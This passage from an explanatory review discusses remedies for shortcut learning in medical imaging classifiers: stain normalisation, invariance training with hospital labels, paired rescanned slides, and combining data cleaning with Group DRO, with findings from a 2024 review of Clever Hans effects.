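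The usual form of deletion here is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every slide to match a reference. It seems too weak on its own. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a study of 20 encoders in which performance still dropped between hospitals after stain normalisation and a correction of the features for each hospital. Normalisation can also do damage. *SemaNorm* (2026) found that conventional methods shifted the features even of encoders that were already robust to staining, which suggests that these methods alter more than colour. Its own method, which trains the normaliser to preserve the shapes of cells and the encoder's features, reduced the shift.

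Invariance training is a better starting point than fixed preprocessing, and the hospital labels it needs are already in the records. If disease is more common at some hospitals than others, developers should reweight the images before training or use a conditional penalty. If one hospital supplied all the sick patients and another all the healthy ones, hospital labels are useless and the developers need more data.

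The most useful extra data may be matched images of the same tissue, scanned or stained in more than one way. Because the tissue is the same within each pair, any difference in the features must come from the processing. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses such pairs to train encoders and recommends them as a practical resource. They are easier to collect in pathology than in radiology, because pathologists can rescan a stored slide, while radiologists would have to expose the patient to a second X-ray.

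### Combining the remedies

Developers can use both remedies together, but the second may add little. *MaskMedPaint* (2024), which repaints everything outside the region of interest in the style of a new hospital's images, argues that changes to the data can always be combined with changes to the training. On the inverted skin images, Group DRO alone raised AUROC by 0.10 and cleaning alone by about 0.14, but the two together raised it by only 0.16. Most of their benefit overlapped because both acted on the same artefacts, and the combination did worse than Group DRO alone on most of the external collections. Pewton and colleagues had more success combining the two remedies against large dark corners.

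Combining the two approaches seems more promising when each handles a different cue. For example, developers could black out the corner markers on their X-rays and then train the network to ignore the hospital's noise pattern. Removing only the markers could make the classifier rely more on the noise. The skin studies did not test this, since they applied both approaches to the same seven artefacts.

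Invariance training might also remove the traces that deletion leaves behind. After inpainting markers, developers could keep the labels showing which images had them and train a cue head to recognise the inpainted images. Reversing the cue head's gradients would then discourage the encoder from representing the fill. This would take less work than adding matching fills to the other class and would not hide any more tissue, but unlike deletion alone, it would need counterexamples.

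### What researchers do in practice

Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them in detail. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended signals.) They found three families of remedies, which manipulate the data, separate or suppress features inside the network, or use medical knowledge to guide the classifier. The first two roughly match deletion and invariance training. Lung outlines, an example of medical knowledge, can serve either.

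The 37 papers are a poor guide to how often developers use each remedy, because the reviewers selected them for their relevance to shortcut learning. The review found that most current machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it, so their authors have no evidence on whether their classifiers need either remedy. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues call for standard benchmarks, automatic detection tools, and research that combines detection with mitigation.
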